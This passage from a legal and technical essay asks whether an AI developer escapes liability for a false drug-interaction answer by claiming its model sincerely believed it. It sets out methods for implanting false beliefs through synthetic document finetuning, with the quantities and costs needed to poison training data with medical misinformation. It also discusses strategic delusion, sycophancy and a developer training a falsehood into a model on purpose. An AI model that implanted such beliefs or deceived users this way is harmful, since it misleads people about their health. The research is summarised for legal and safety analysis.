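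The Armstrongs' lawyers argued that principal and agent are one in law, so a court could combine Strain's knowledge with Skinner's words and find fraud. The trial judge, Devlin J, had written an article on this problem when he was a barrister. In it he distinguished an "innocent division" of the ingredients of fraud, in which the principal inadvertently fails to pass on what he knows, from a "fraudulent division", in which he withholds it in the hope that the agent will say something false. He acquitted Strain of fraud only "with reservations", but he found that the division was innocent and dismissed the claim. He reasoned that nobody can "add an innocent state of mind to an innocent state of mind" and produce a dishonest one, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

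According to a summary of his judgment in *Armstrong v Strain*, Devlin J also thought that a man may know a fact in the sense that someone once told him and he has "pigeon-holed it somewhere in his brain", but that deceit requires him to be fully conscious of it.

A company that develops AI may divide knowledge in the same way. Suppose a pharmacologist on its staff knows that the two medicines are dangerous together but has never seen the health assistant's answer. The manager who approves the release has seen the answer but doesn't know it is false. Both are innocent, and on the reasoning in *Armstrong* a court could not combine what they know to find the company fraudulent. But Singleton LJ warned that if one officer of a company writes something untrue when many of his colleagues know the facts, a court may well find that he didn't believe it or didn't care. Singleton LJ may have thought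 an officer's ignorance is harder to believe when so many of his colleagues know the facts.

This outcome would not protect the developer from a claim in negligence. The Armstrongs' barrister wanted to keep such a claim open, but a decision of the previous year prevented the court from considering it. *Hedley Byrne* later removed that obstacle, so a claimant today who failed to prove fraud could still allege that the company was careless because nobody asked the pharmacologist to read the answers.

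### A principal who wants the agent ignorant

Neither *Cornfoot* nor *Armstrong* protects a principal who deliberately uses an honest agent to deceive. In *Ludgater v Love* (1881), which Devlin J cited on this point, a farmer sent his son to sell sheep that had a disease called the rot, but concealed the disease from his son. The son told the buyer in good faith that the sheep were sound, and the father was liable for fraud. Romer LJ stated the general rule in *Armstrong* that a principal is liable if he fraudulently causes an innocent agent to pass on a misrepresentation.

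The developer in variant C went further than keeping quiet and trained the falsehood into the model. The farmer risked his son noticing that the sheep were ill or refusing to vouch for them, and the training removed most of that risk for the developer. A model that believes the medicines are safe together will give the same answer when a worried user rephrases the question, and it will pass a test designed to catch dishonest models, so its sincerity makes the deception more effective. The model's sincerity is also evidence of planning, since somebody had to decide what it should believe and prepare the training examples. In this variant, proof that the model was sincere would help the claimant.

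The developer in variant C arranged for its model to give the false answer to whoever asked, much as someone who issues a dishonest prospectus addresses any member of the public who might buy shares. The developer might object that it knew nothing of this particular user or conversation. Strain also lacked that knowledge but, unlike the developer, did not know that anyone was giving the assurance.

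Strictly, a language model cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because it is not a legal person. The comparison with *Ludgater* is therefore more favourable to the developer than it needs to be. A manufacturer that knowingly prints a false dosage on a packet could hardly defend itself by saying that the packet had no dishonest intention. A court could likewise treat the health assistant as the means by which the company made its own statement.

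### Trading programs and their programmer

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract dispute, the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when software operates without supervision. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program designed by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. Boonen wanted the program to keep running even when the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price from, so he gave it a fallback price at which it would sell one ether for 10 bitcoin.

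In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its programs, which lost access to prices on other exchanges. As a result, Quoine's software closed out two customers who had borrowed ether, buying ether for them from B2C2 at or just under the fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine discovered the 13 trades the next day and cancelled them, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the rule that a party cannot enforce a contract if it knew the other party was mistaken about a fundamental term. But nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when the programs made them. Two legal scholars, Low and Mik, had pointed out that if that were enough to defeat the rule, anyone who traded by algorithm would be immune from it, which they thought could not be right. The honest-error defence would create a similar immunity for anyone who speaks through a model.

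The majority avoided this result by examining the programmer's knowledge. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything he or B2C2 learned later, up to the time of the contract, because a person who discovers the problem and leaves the program running may be taking advantage of it. They found that Boonen had no such knowledge or aim, so the trades stood. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let a court set a contract aside if a reasonable person would have found the mistake obvious.

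The Singapore Court of Appeal confined its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. B2C2's software could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. A language model's developer, by contrast, does not write the model's answers and usually cannot list them in advance. The court's reasoning therefore fits variant C, where the developer chose the false answer, much better than variant B, where the developer chose only a training method.

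The majority's approach to knowledge of a mistake applies more widely. It did not require the programmer to have known of the exact mistake, only to have contemplated that type of mistake. A developer may likewise foresee that its model will be wrong about some drug interactions without knowing which ones. But foreseeing occasional errors is not the same as disbelieving a particular answer, and would probably not be enough for a claim in deceit. In negligence, by contrast, a claimant has to show that the type of error was foreseeable.

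### Strategic delusion and the honest spokesperson

In variant C the developer sets out to create a false belief. Evans and colleagues were also concerned that training might create one when nobody intended it, which is the process they call strategic delusion. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Some false statement earns the system a reward in training, for instance because raters like it.
2. The developer also rewards honesty, by checking whether the system's statements match its beliefs.
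3. If the system states the falsehood without believing it, it fails the honesty check. If it tells the truth, it loses the reward for the false statement.
4. If it comes to believe the falsehood and states it, it collects both rewards, so training favours that outcome.

Suppose the developer in variant B gives the health assistant two points for a reassuring answer and two points for an answer that matches its belief (the numbers are invented). An assistant that believes the combination is dangerous scores two points whether it warns the user or reassures her. An assistant that believes the combination is safe, and says so, scores four. The honesty check, which the developer added as a safeguard, therefore lets an assistant with the false belief score higher than one with the true belief.

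The points create an incentive for the model to hold the false belief, but training may not produce that belief. The model might instead learn to hide its real belief from the check, or other medical training might keep the belief accurate. Evans and colleagues offered the argument in 2021 as a reason not to rely on honesty standards alone, and did not report an experiment. Researchers have since deliberately implanted false facts in models. Evans and colleagues considered deliberate delusion potentially worse than the accidental kind, because a developer could use the system where its false beliefs mislead users most and interfere least with its performance. If developers could switch a model's beliefs on demand, it might believe a sales claim only while talking to customers.

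In law, strategic delusion could fall in any column of the table. A developer might be blameless if it had no reason to expect the delusion. It would look negligent if it ignored published warnings about its reward scheme. If it saw the false belief form and kept it because it helped sell subscriptions, the case would be close to variant C.

Evans and colleagues also describe a company spokesperson who says something she believes but other staff know to be false. They suggest that we might say the company lied even though she did not. English courts would first ask why she didn't know. If her colleagues kept the facts from her so that she would mislead the public, the company is in the farmer's position. If they never thought to tell her, its position is closer to Strain's, subject to what Singleton LJ said about companies.

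The example was really about AI systems with many parts. In a health assistant, one component might look up drug records and another might write the replies. If the first had the correct entry but failed to pass it on, the second could sincerely write that the medicines were safe. No component would have stated anything it disbelieved, so the system would not have broken a rule that required only honesty. A rule that required truthfulness could still hold the company accountable, provided that the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the error.

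### Objective standards for systems without intentions

Ayres and Balkin would make the model's state of mind irrelevant. Because present AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, Ayres and Balkin propose applying to AI two methods the law already uses for companies, which have no single mind. The law sometimes ascribes an intention to a company and sometimes measures its conduct against an objective standard such as reasonable care. Under their proposal, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human defendant would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and deploy an AI program would be liable for failing to act reasonably.

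That is stricter than the rule for human speakers, and Ayres and Balkin justify the difference by looking at why the human rule is lenient. American law protects people who make honest mistakes about public figures partly because fear of liability would stop others from saying true and valuable things. A program has no political liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They also consider the objection that listeners have a right to receive what an AI system produces, and reply that courts do not excuse a malicious libel because someone wanted to hear it.

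The reply seems incomplete, because fear of liability can still make developers overly cautious. A developer that faces liability for every careless falsehood may make its model refuse to answer useful questions, which would leave its users worse off.

If courts adopted the proposal, the difference between deceit and negligence would largely disappear for AI statements, and the honest-error defence would not help the developer. At present the difference remains, because a claimant in deceit has to prove what the people at the company actually knew. Ascribing an intention to the model would not be enough to prove deceit either, because a court could presume that the health assistant intended the user to rely on its answer, and the assistant might still have believed that answer.

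Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to treat AI conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should call such conduct intentional for a particular legal purpose. Their proposal would not make AI systems legal persons. It might help a developer, since a court that examined a model's intentions could also hear evidence that the model was sincere. But it would not change what the developer itself knew in variant C.

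Dickinson thinks American defamation law can already handle language models without any inquiry into the machine. He cites a 1983 case from Georgia in which a telephone directory printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The publisher could be liable, although nobody had meant to write that, because liability depended on human fault and the fact of publication. He argues that the creator of a language model is likewise liable if a defective design caused the libel, or if the creator learns of the libel and continues to publish it when it could have corrected the error.

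### California's AB 316

California law bars one way of shifting responsibility to the machine. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Assembly Bill 316 added the section, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its starting date as 1 January 2026.

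The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no case in which this defence had succeeded. As an example of an attempt, it cited Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, which a Canadian tribunal rejected. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text addresses this concern by letting defendants raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

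The ban does not obviously cover a plea that the model sincerely believed its answer, because the plea concerns what the model believed and the ban concerns what caused the harm. A developer could use the plea to deny that anyone had lied without claiming that the model acted alone. The plea would come closer to the ban if the developer added that the model had formed the belief by itself and that the company was therefore not responsible. In variant D the developer would need neither argument, because it could say that nobody could have foreseen the interaction, an argument the section expressly preserves.

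Foreseeability may be the larger gap. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in *AB 316* (2025) that systems that learn can behave in ways their developers do not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeability and blame. A developer that cannot argue that its system acted autonomously may therefore argue that the same events were unforeseeable.

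### The shipowner who believed in his ship

*The Ethics of Belief* (1877), an essay by the English mathematician and philosopher W. K. Clifford, describes a shipowner who is sincere but still to blame. He is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He knows that she has often needed repairs, and he has heard doubts that she is seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself that she has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence and dismisses his suspicions of the builders. By the time she sails, he is sincerely convinced that she is safe. She sinks, and he collects the insurance.

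Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the deaths. The man sincerely believed his ship was safe, but he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had, and he had come to believe it by stifling his doubts. Clifford thought he would have been equally guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Tort law doesn't go that far. A negligence claim requires damage, so a careless developer whose model happens to give the right answer owes nobody compensation.

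The analogy with AI is imperfect because the shipowner formed his own belief, whereas a developer forms the model's. This difference mostly counts against the developer. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, and the shipowner might say in mitigation that he had deceived himself before he noticed. But a company selects training data and reward schemes over months, with expert staff and written records. The developer in variant B resembles someone who gives the shipowner comforting thoughts until he stops worrying. The shipowner's position is worse in one respect, because he had felt the doubts himself, while a developer may have no warning about one drug combination among the many that its model can discuss.

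### When the developer believed it too

The developer's best defense is to plead its own belief instead of the model's. Its staff also thought that the two medicines were safe together, and they had good grounds. In variant D, this defense succeeds against both deceit and negligence. Evans and colleagues similarly see no case for a sanction when misleading information from others causes a falsehood, because the falsehood was probably not negligent. Variant A is less clear because, although the drug reference misled the model, the developer had chosen that reference when a newer one existed.

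For most statements, though, nobody at the company will have held any belief, because a general-purpose model can produce millions of factual claims that no employee has ever considered. A claimant might argue that the company therefore makes those statements without belief in their truth, which is fraud under Lord Herschell's test. That argument is probably too broad, since it would also apply to an encyclopaedia publisher that has not read every entry. The publisher does not commit fraud if it honestly thinks its editors are reliable, and a developer that had tested its model and trusted the results could defend itself in the same way.

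A developer would have more difficulty if its tests had shown that the model often guessed about medicines, particularly if it had marketed the assistant as reliable. The same applies if it had received a pharmacist's report of the error and left the answer uncorrected. After the report, it would know both that the statement was false and that its model was making it, a combination the Armstrongs could not prove against Strain.

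## False beliefs that come from training data

How much a developer could have known about a false answer depends partly on why the model gave it. A model may repeat a falsehood without believing it, because certain words usually follow others in its training text. The training text can also leave the model guessing, or give it a stable false belief. The honest-error defence requires that the model believed what it said, so it covers only the last case, but a user can't tell from the answer which case it is.

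Early tests couldn't distinguish belief from imitation either. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The best model they tried answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. The last result makes sense if the models were imitating people, because a larger model predicts human writing more accurately, including its superstitions. But TruthfulQA graded only the answers, and a model that says breaking a mirror brings bad luck may only be predicting how such passages continue. The test is now mainly of historical interest, because preference feedback has since reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to studies cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Newer models may also have trained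 on the questions, which have long been public.

### Implanting a false belief

Researchers get better evidence by choosing a falsehood themselves and training it into a model. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describe a way to do this in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They had safety uses in mind. A model with false beliefs about how to make the poison ricin, for instance, would give useless instructions to anyone who got past its refusals. The method has four steps:

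1. The researchers write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the false claim is true, with supporting background.
2. A language model extracts the key facts and lists kinds of document that might mention them, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. It writes many documents of each kind, then criticises and revises them.
4. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents as if they were more pretraining text.

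In this process, the target model learns only to predict documents written as if the falsehood were true, and nobody trains it to tell a user the falsehood. If it later relies on the falsehood in a conversation or a calculation, it has generalised from those documents, much as it would from ordinary pretraining data.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to implant 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. For each fact they used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They added 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without them the model brought up the false fact in unrelated conversations. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact, or $16 with a cheaper model. The false belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

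They also varied the documents to find out what made them effective. Consistency and a clear statement of the false fact mattered a great deal, while realism mattered much less. The results hardly changed when they replaced the invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removed every sign of authority. Earlier research had suggested that models learn to rely more on sources that look reliable, so the question is still open, but a developer would be unwise to assume that a claim will have less effect in training because the page looks disreputable.

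The synthetic documents in these experiments all agreed with one another, whereas a falsehood on the internet usually appears alongside corrections. The experiments therefore show that text alone can create a false belief, and roughly how much text is enough, but not how often this happens by accident.

### Which implanted facts behaved like beliefs

A model that has merely memorised a sentence should fail at tasks that depend on the sentence's claim but don't mention it. Slocum and colleagues tested this with false claims, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models generally used the implanted claims in such tasks, except for the most absurd ones.

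The researchers then tested whether the beliefs held up when challenged. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Most of the implanted beliefs persisted, and the models' replies often defended them with details from the synthetic documents. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

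For the internal evidence, the researchers trained a truth probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted ones. It mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and used 20 untouched facts for comparison. They trained each probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one.

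| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | Missed all of them |
| Recent event that the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | Missed three of five |
| Plausible technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected them |
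| Falsehood that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected them |

Detection by the stricter probe does not prove disbelief, because the probe may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style, which included more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Still, the less a falsehood conflicted with what the model had already learned, the more it behaved like ordinary knowledge. Slocum and colleagues could predict around 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most measures from the probability that the original model gave to the false answer.

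The health assistant's error is a plausible technical falsehood, and little in the model's earlier training may have contradicted it. In variant A, the interaction may have become known so recently that the model had never trained on a correct account. A false belief would then be easy to create and would look genuine on every test. In variant C, the developer would have to override some correct information, but this would probably not be hard if only a few papers mentioned the interaction.

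The gravity example is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues implanted a false inverse cube law of gravity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and the model used it to solve a physics problem. When they gave it descriptions of both laws and asked which was correct, it chose the real one. A model's belief has to be stable, so Haiku didn't believe the false law, even though it acted on it. The engineers in the invented case, who asked the same neutral question many times, would have missed this. They should also have shown the assistant the old and new entries side by side and asked which was right.

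*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates part of this work, argues that such results are normal, and that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies but few beliefs clear enough to check easily. This is a problem for a developer who relies on honest error, because the second step of that defence needs a yes or no. The tendencies mostly agreed for the plausible facts in the table, so "yes" seems fair there, but there may be no good answer for the gravity law.

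A falsehood in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers, has a weaker effect than one in the training data. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training models to absorb whatever facts the prompt contained worked better than prompting the original model, but the models still abandoned the belief when challenged over several turns. Many products put reference documents in the prompt. If the developer in variant A had put its old drug reference there, the assistant would probably have been repeating an entry it didn't firmly believe, and the honest-error defence would be weaker.

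### Medical misinformation in ordinary training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a public pretraining dataset that many developers have used. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100. They then trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For the poisoned models, they replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the training text with false articles. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters. To measure the harm, they reviewed hundreds of passages that the models had produced from openings such as a drug's name followed by "risks".

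Alber and colleagues then tried smaller amounts of false text, and found that replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens was enough to make a model more likely to produce medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that for vaccine misinformation, replacing one million tokens out of 100 billion with text from 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. A million tokens is also about where false beliefs started to appear in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on concentrated text, while Alber and colleagues scattered the false articles through pretraining. Still, the absolute amount of false text may be more informative than its percentage, which looks negligible.

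The poisoned models matched the clean one on standard medical benchmarks such as MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. These exams cover all of medicine, so a model can be wrong about vaccines and lose few marks. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues taught models false instructions for making ricin and methamphetamine, the models' scores on college chemistry did not fall. If a developer tests a health assistant only with exam questions, a good score is therefore weak evidence that the model has no false belief about a particular drug combination.

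False text on one medical topic can also affect what a model says about others. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that the heavily poisoned models produced more harmful content about medical concepts the attack had not targeted. The effect may not extend far beyond medicine. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a probe study on Llama-3 8B, unrelated beliefs stayed largely stable after training on a falsehood. A developer who discovers one planted medical error therefore has reason to check the model's other medical claims before checking unrelated subjects.

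Alber and colleagues measured harmful text but didn't test for belief. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones and completed sentences rather than answering patients. Some of the harmful passages may have been the kind of repetition found with TruthfulQA. A developer could not use this study to argue that a poisoned model sincerely believes its errors.

### When a wrong answer is only a guess

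In both sets of experiments, many documents stated the falsehood. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can also generate falsehoods when every training document is true, because some facts appear too rarely for it to learn them.

Their proof turns text generation into a yes-or-no test. Take all the plausible statements on some subject, and let $V$ be the valid ones and $E$ the errors. Use the model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then test the judge on an equal mixture of valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and random errors. A model that judges badly must also generate errors, because

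$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the judge's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The term $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is normally small after pretraining.

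Birthdays are a good example because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. Suppose the training data omit one birthday in five. For those people, the model can only spread its probability across all the dates, so the judge rejects the true date along with the false ones. True dates make up half of the test mixture, so the judge is wrong about roughly 10 per cent of it. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, which makes $|V|/|E|$ about 0.003. If $\delta$ is negligible, the model must be wrong at least $2 \times 0.1 - 0.003$ of the time, or nearly 20 per cent.

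A developer can estimate how much its training data omit by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method statisticians have long used. Kalai and colleagues apply it to model errors. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound gives no useful minimum error rate once the training set is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements, though a further assumption about probabilities removes this limitation.

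The 20 per cent figure does not apply to the question of whether two medicines are safe together. That question has one right answer and one wrong one, so $|V|/|E|$ equals 1. The judge's error rate can hardly exceed one half, so the right-hand side of the formula is about zero at most, which is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues need separate theorems for true-or-false questions. The birthday argument fits better when a patient asks for a dose, or for the name of the trial that tested the combination.

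Sparse data is still a realistic worry in medicine. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in the Pile and found that the names of specific medications were among the rarest. Passages that mention two particular medications together must be even rarer.

After pretraining, a developer could train the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would be better only when the chance of being right was above 50 per cent. Kalai and colleagues want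 the main benchmarks to change their scoring, since adding a few more hallucination tests would leave the incentive in place. Each developer chooses what to reward in its own training, even though no single developer controls the public benchmarks.

A model that is guessing, unlike one that holds a belief, usually changes its answer when someone repeats the question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though he was born in the autumn. A model with an implanted belief that cakes should be baked at 450°F would give that temperature each time it was asked.

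A model that repeats its answer may still be unsure of it. If developers set it to always choose its most probable answer, it will give the same one whether its confidence is 51 or 99 per cent. Someone who wants to know whether the health assistant guessed should also ask it for a probability, as Smolin and Wilder did.

### What the developer could have seen or filtered

Developers routinely filter training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from pretraining data and reported no loss of unrelated abilities. A filter for false medical claims is much harder to build, because it has to check claims against a reliable reference rather than just detect a subject.

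Outdated text is easiest to catch when it comes from a known source. In variant A, a program could have compared the two editions of the drug reference and listed every entry that had changed. This is harder on the open web, where many pages carry no date. Filters built to catch tampering won't help. Alber and colleagues classified Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, as safe from deliberate corruption because nobody can plant a falsehood in a book printed a century ago, but they noted that its medicine may be out of date. Correcting an outdated belief after training may not be expensive. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught models about true recent events at least as well as real documents did, and at the prices Slocum and colleagues paid, a set of documents about one drug interaction would cost less than $100.

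To guard against planted falsehoods, a developer could check who can add text to each source. Alber and colleagues sorted the Pile this way. They classed PubMed (the US National Library of Medicine's collection of research papers), court opinions and most books as stable, and raw web pages, question-and-answer sites and video subtitles as vulnerable. PubMed supplied most of the medical terms, but web pages supplied a significant share, so a developer who dropped them would also lose real medical text.

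Another option is to screen the model's answers. Alber and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract the medical claims from each passage and checked them against a database of 416,302 medical relationships. The screen caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the accuracy of its alarms, was 85.7 per cent, which implies that about one alarm in five was false. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, says the screen runs in nearly real time and is easy to deploy on consumer hardware. The choice of database matters a great deal, because another one they tried contained only about 11 per cent of the true, harmless relationships and would have raised alarms over most correct answers. The database they used came from PubMed, so in variant D, where the medical literature was wrong, the screen would have let the assistant's answer through.

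One-sided data is harder to filter because every document may be accurate. Suppose the health assistant had trained mostly on material from the makers of the second medicine, and this material reported the medicine's benefits correctly but rarely mentioned other drugs. A fact-checker would find nothing to remove, but the developer could have noticed the imbalance by counting how many documents came from each source. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, models trained on conversations from one political side shifted their answers most on closely related questions and less on distant ones, but the training still influenced a task that was not directly political. Political opinions differ from facts about drugs, so this is only indirect evidence about medicine.

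Where data is sparse, filtering can make things worse by removing some of the few passages that mention a rare fact. A developer with access to its own training data could find the gaps by counting drug pairs, as Alber and colleagues counted medical terms across the whole Pile. It could then add reliable text about the rare pairs, or train the assistant to refer questions about them to a pharmacist.

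In variant C the developer chose the false text, so no filter was needed. Training on that text may have left evidence in the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's internal activity, and that simple tools can detect these changes, which indicate what the subject was. An investigator with access to the model before and after fine-tuning might therefore discover that someone had trained it specifically on the second medicine, even if the training documents were gone.

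## Feedback that rewards agreement, and whether it changes what a model believes

Preference feedback could have taught the health assistant to tell the user that her two medicines were safe together even if every document in its training data had been accurate. In variant B, this happens because the raters preferred reassuring answers. The honest-error defence requires the model to have believed what it said, and most of the evidence suggests that this kind of feedback changes what models say more than what they believe. The defence may therefore fail even though nobody at the company wanted a false answer.

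### How ratings can reward a false answer

Suppose a user writes that she really needs both medicines and asks whether they are fine together. The model drafts two replies. One tells her that they are, and that people often worry about this needlessly. The other warns her that the combination can be dangerous and tells her to ring a pharmacist. The developer shows both to ten raters who have no medical training and no time to look anything up, and six prefer the reassurance. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

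People cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict their choices. A common method gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With six votes out of ten, the reassurance scores about 0.4 more than the warning. The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In an idealised version of this training, the odds that the assistant gives the reassuring answer become

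$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the assistant originally reassured such users 20 per cent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, it ends up reassuring them about 94 per cent of the time. If $\beta$ is 1, the figure is only 27 per cent. A weak penalty can therefore turn a narrow majority among the raters into almost invariable behaviour. The safety of the medicines does not enter either formula, and could affect the result only through what the raters knew.

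Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in real ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness, and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of those choices. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also favored truthful answers.

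The same team used 266 common misconceptions to test the preference model with which Anthropic had trained Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, and an obscure drug interaction would be hard for most raters.

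Training amplified sycophancy less consistently than in the invented example. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the stage when a model learns from scores. But the model was already sycophantic beforehand, so Sharma and colleagues thought pretraining and fine-tuning had probably contributed. When they instead generated up to 32 answers with another model and kept the highest-scoring one, two forms of sycophancy decreased.

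More recent work finds that raters' preference for agreement is weak and uneven. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. The exceptions depended on the raters. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the margin was slightly negative in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries.

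Developers also use language models as graders, which can introduce an unintended preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for 20 admirable qualities and did not mention agreement. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria and, separately, on criteria that favoured the opposite quality. After 10 training steps, the versions trained on the admirable qualities agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their opposites. After 1,000 steps the difference was 2.95 points, and it was in the same direction for all 20 qualities. The researchers had chosen qualities likely to have this effect, and 20 random ones gave mixed results. The experiment shows that training can amplify a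 grader's bias, but not how much this matters in commercial products. Sycophancy does occur in those products, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it in April 2025.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showing that training models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Lower accuracy doesn't show whether a model's beliefs changed, because a warm model that gives a wrong answer may have lost the right one or may be withholding it.

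### What could happen to the belief

Suppose that before preference feedback, the health assistant put the chance that the two medicines were safe to take together at 5 per cent. After the feedback, it tells a hopeful user that they are safe together. Three things could have happened to its belief.

| Outcome | What tests would find | Effect on the honest-error defence |
|---|---|---|
| Belief changed | It answers "safe" to everyone, including people who ask neutrally | The model was sincere, and the dispute moves to the developer's care in training |
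| Belief intact but overridden | It answers "unsafe" to a neutral question, and still represents the danger while it reassures the hopeful user | The defence fails, because the model did not believe its answer |
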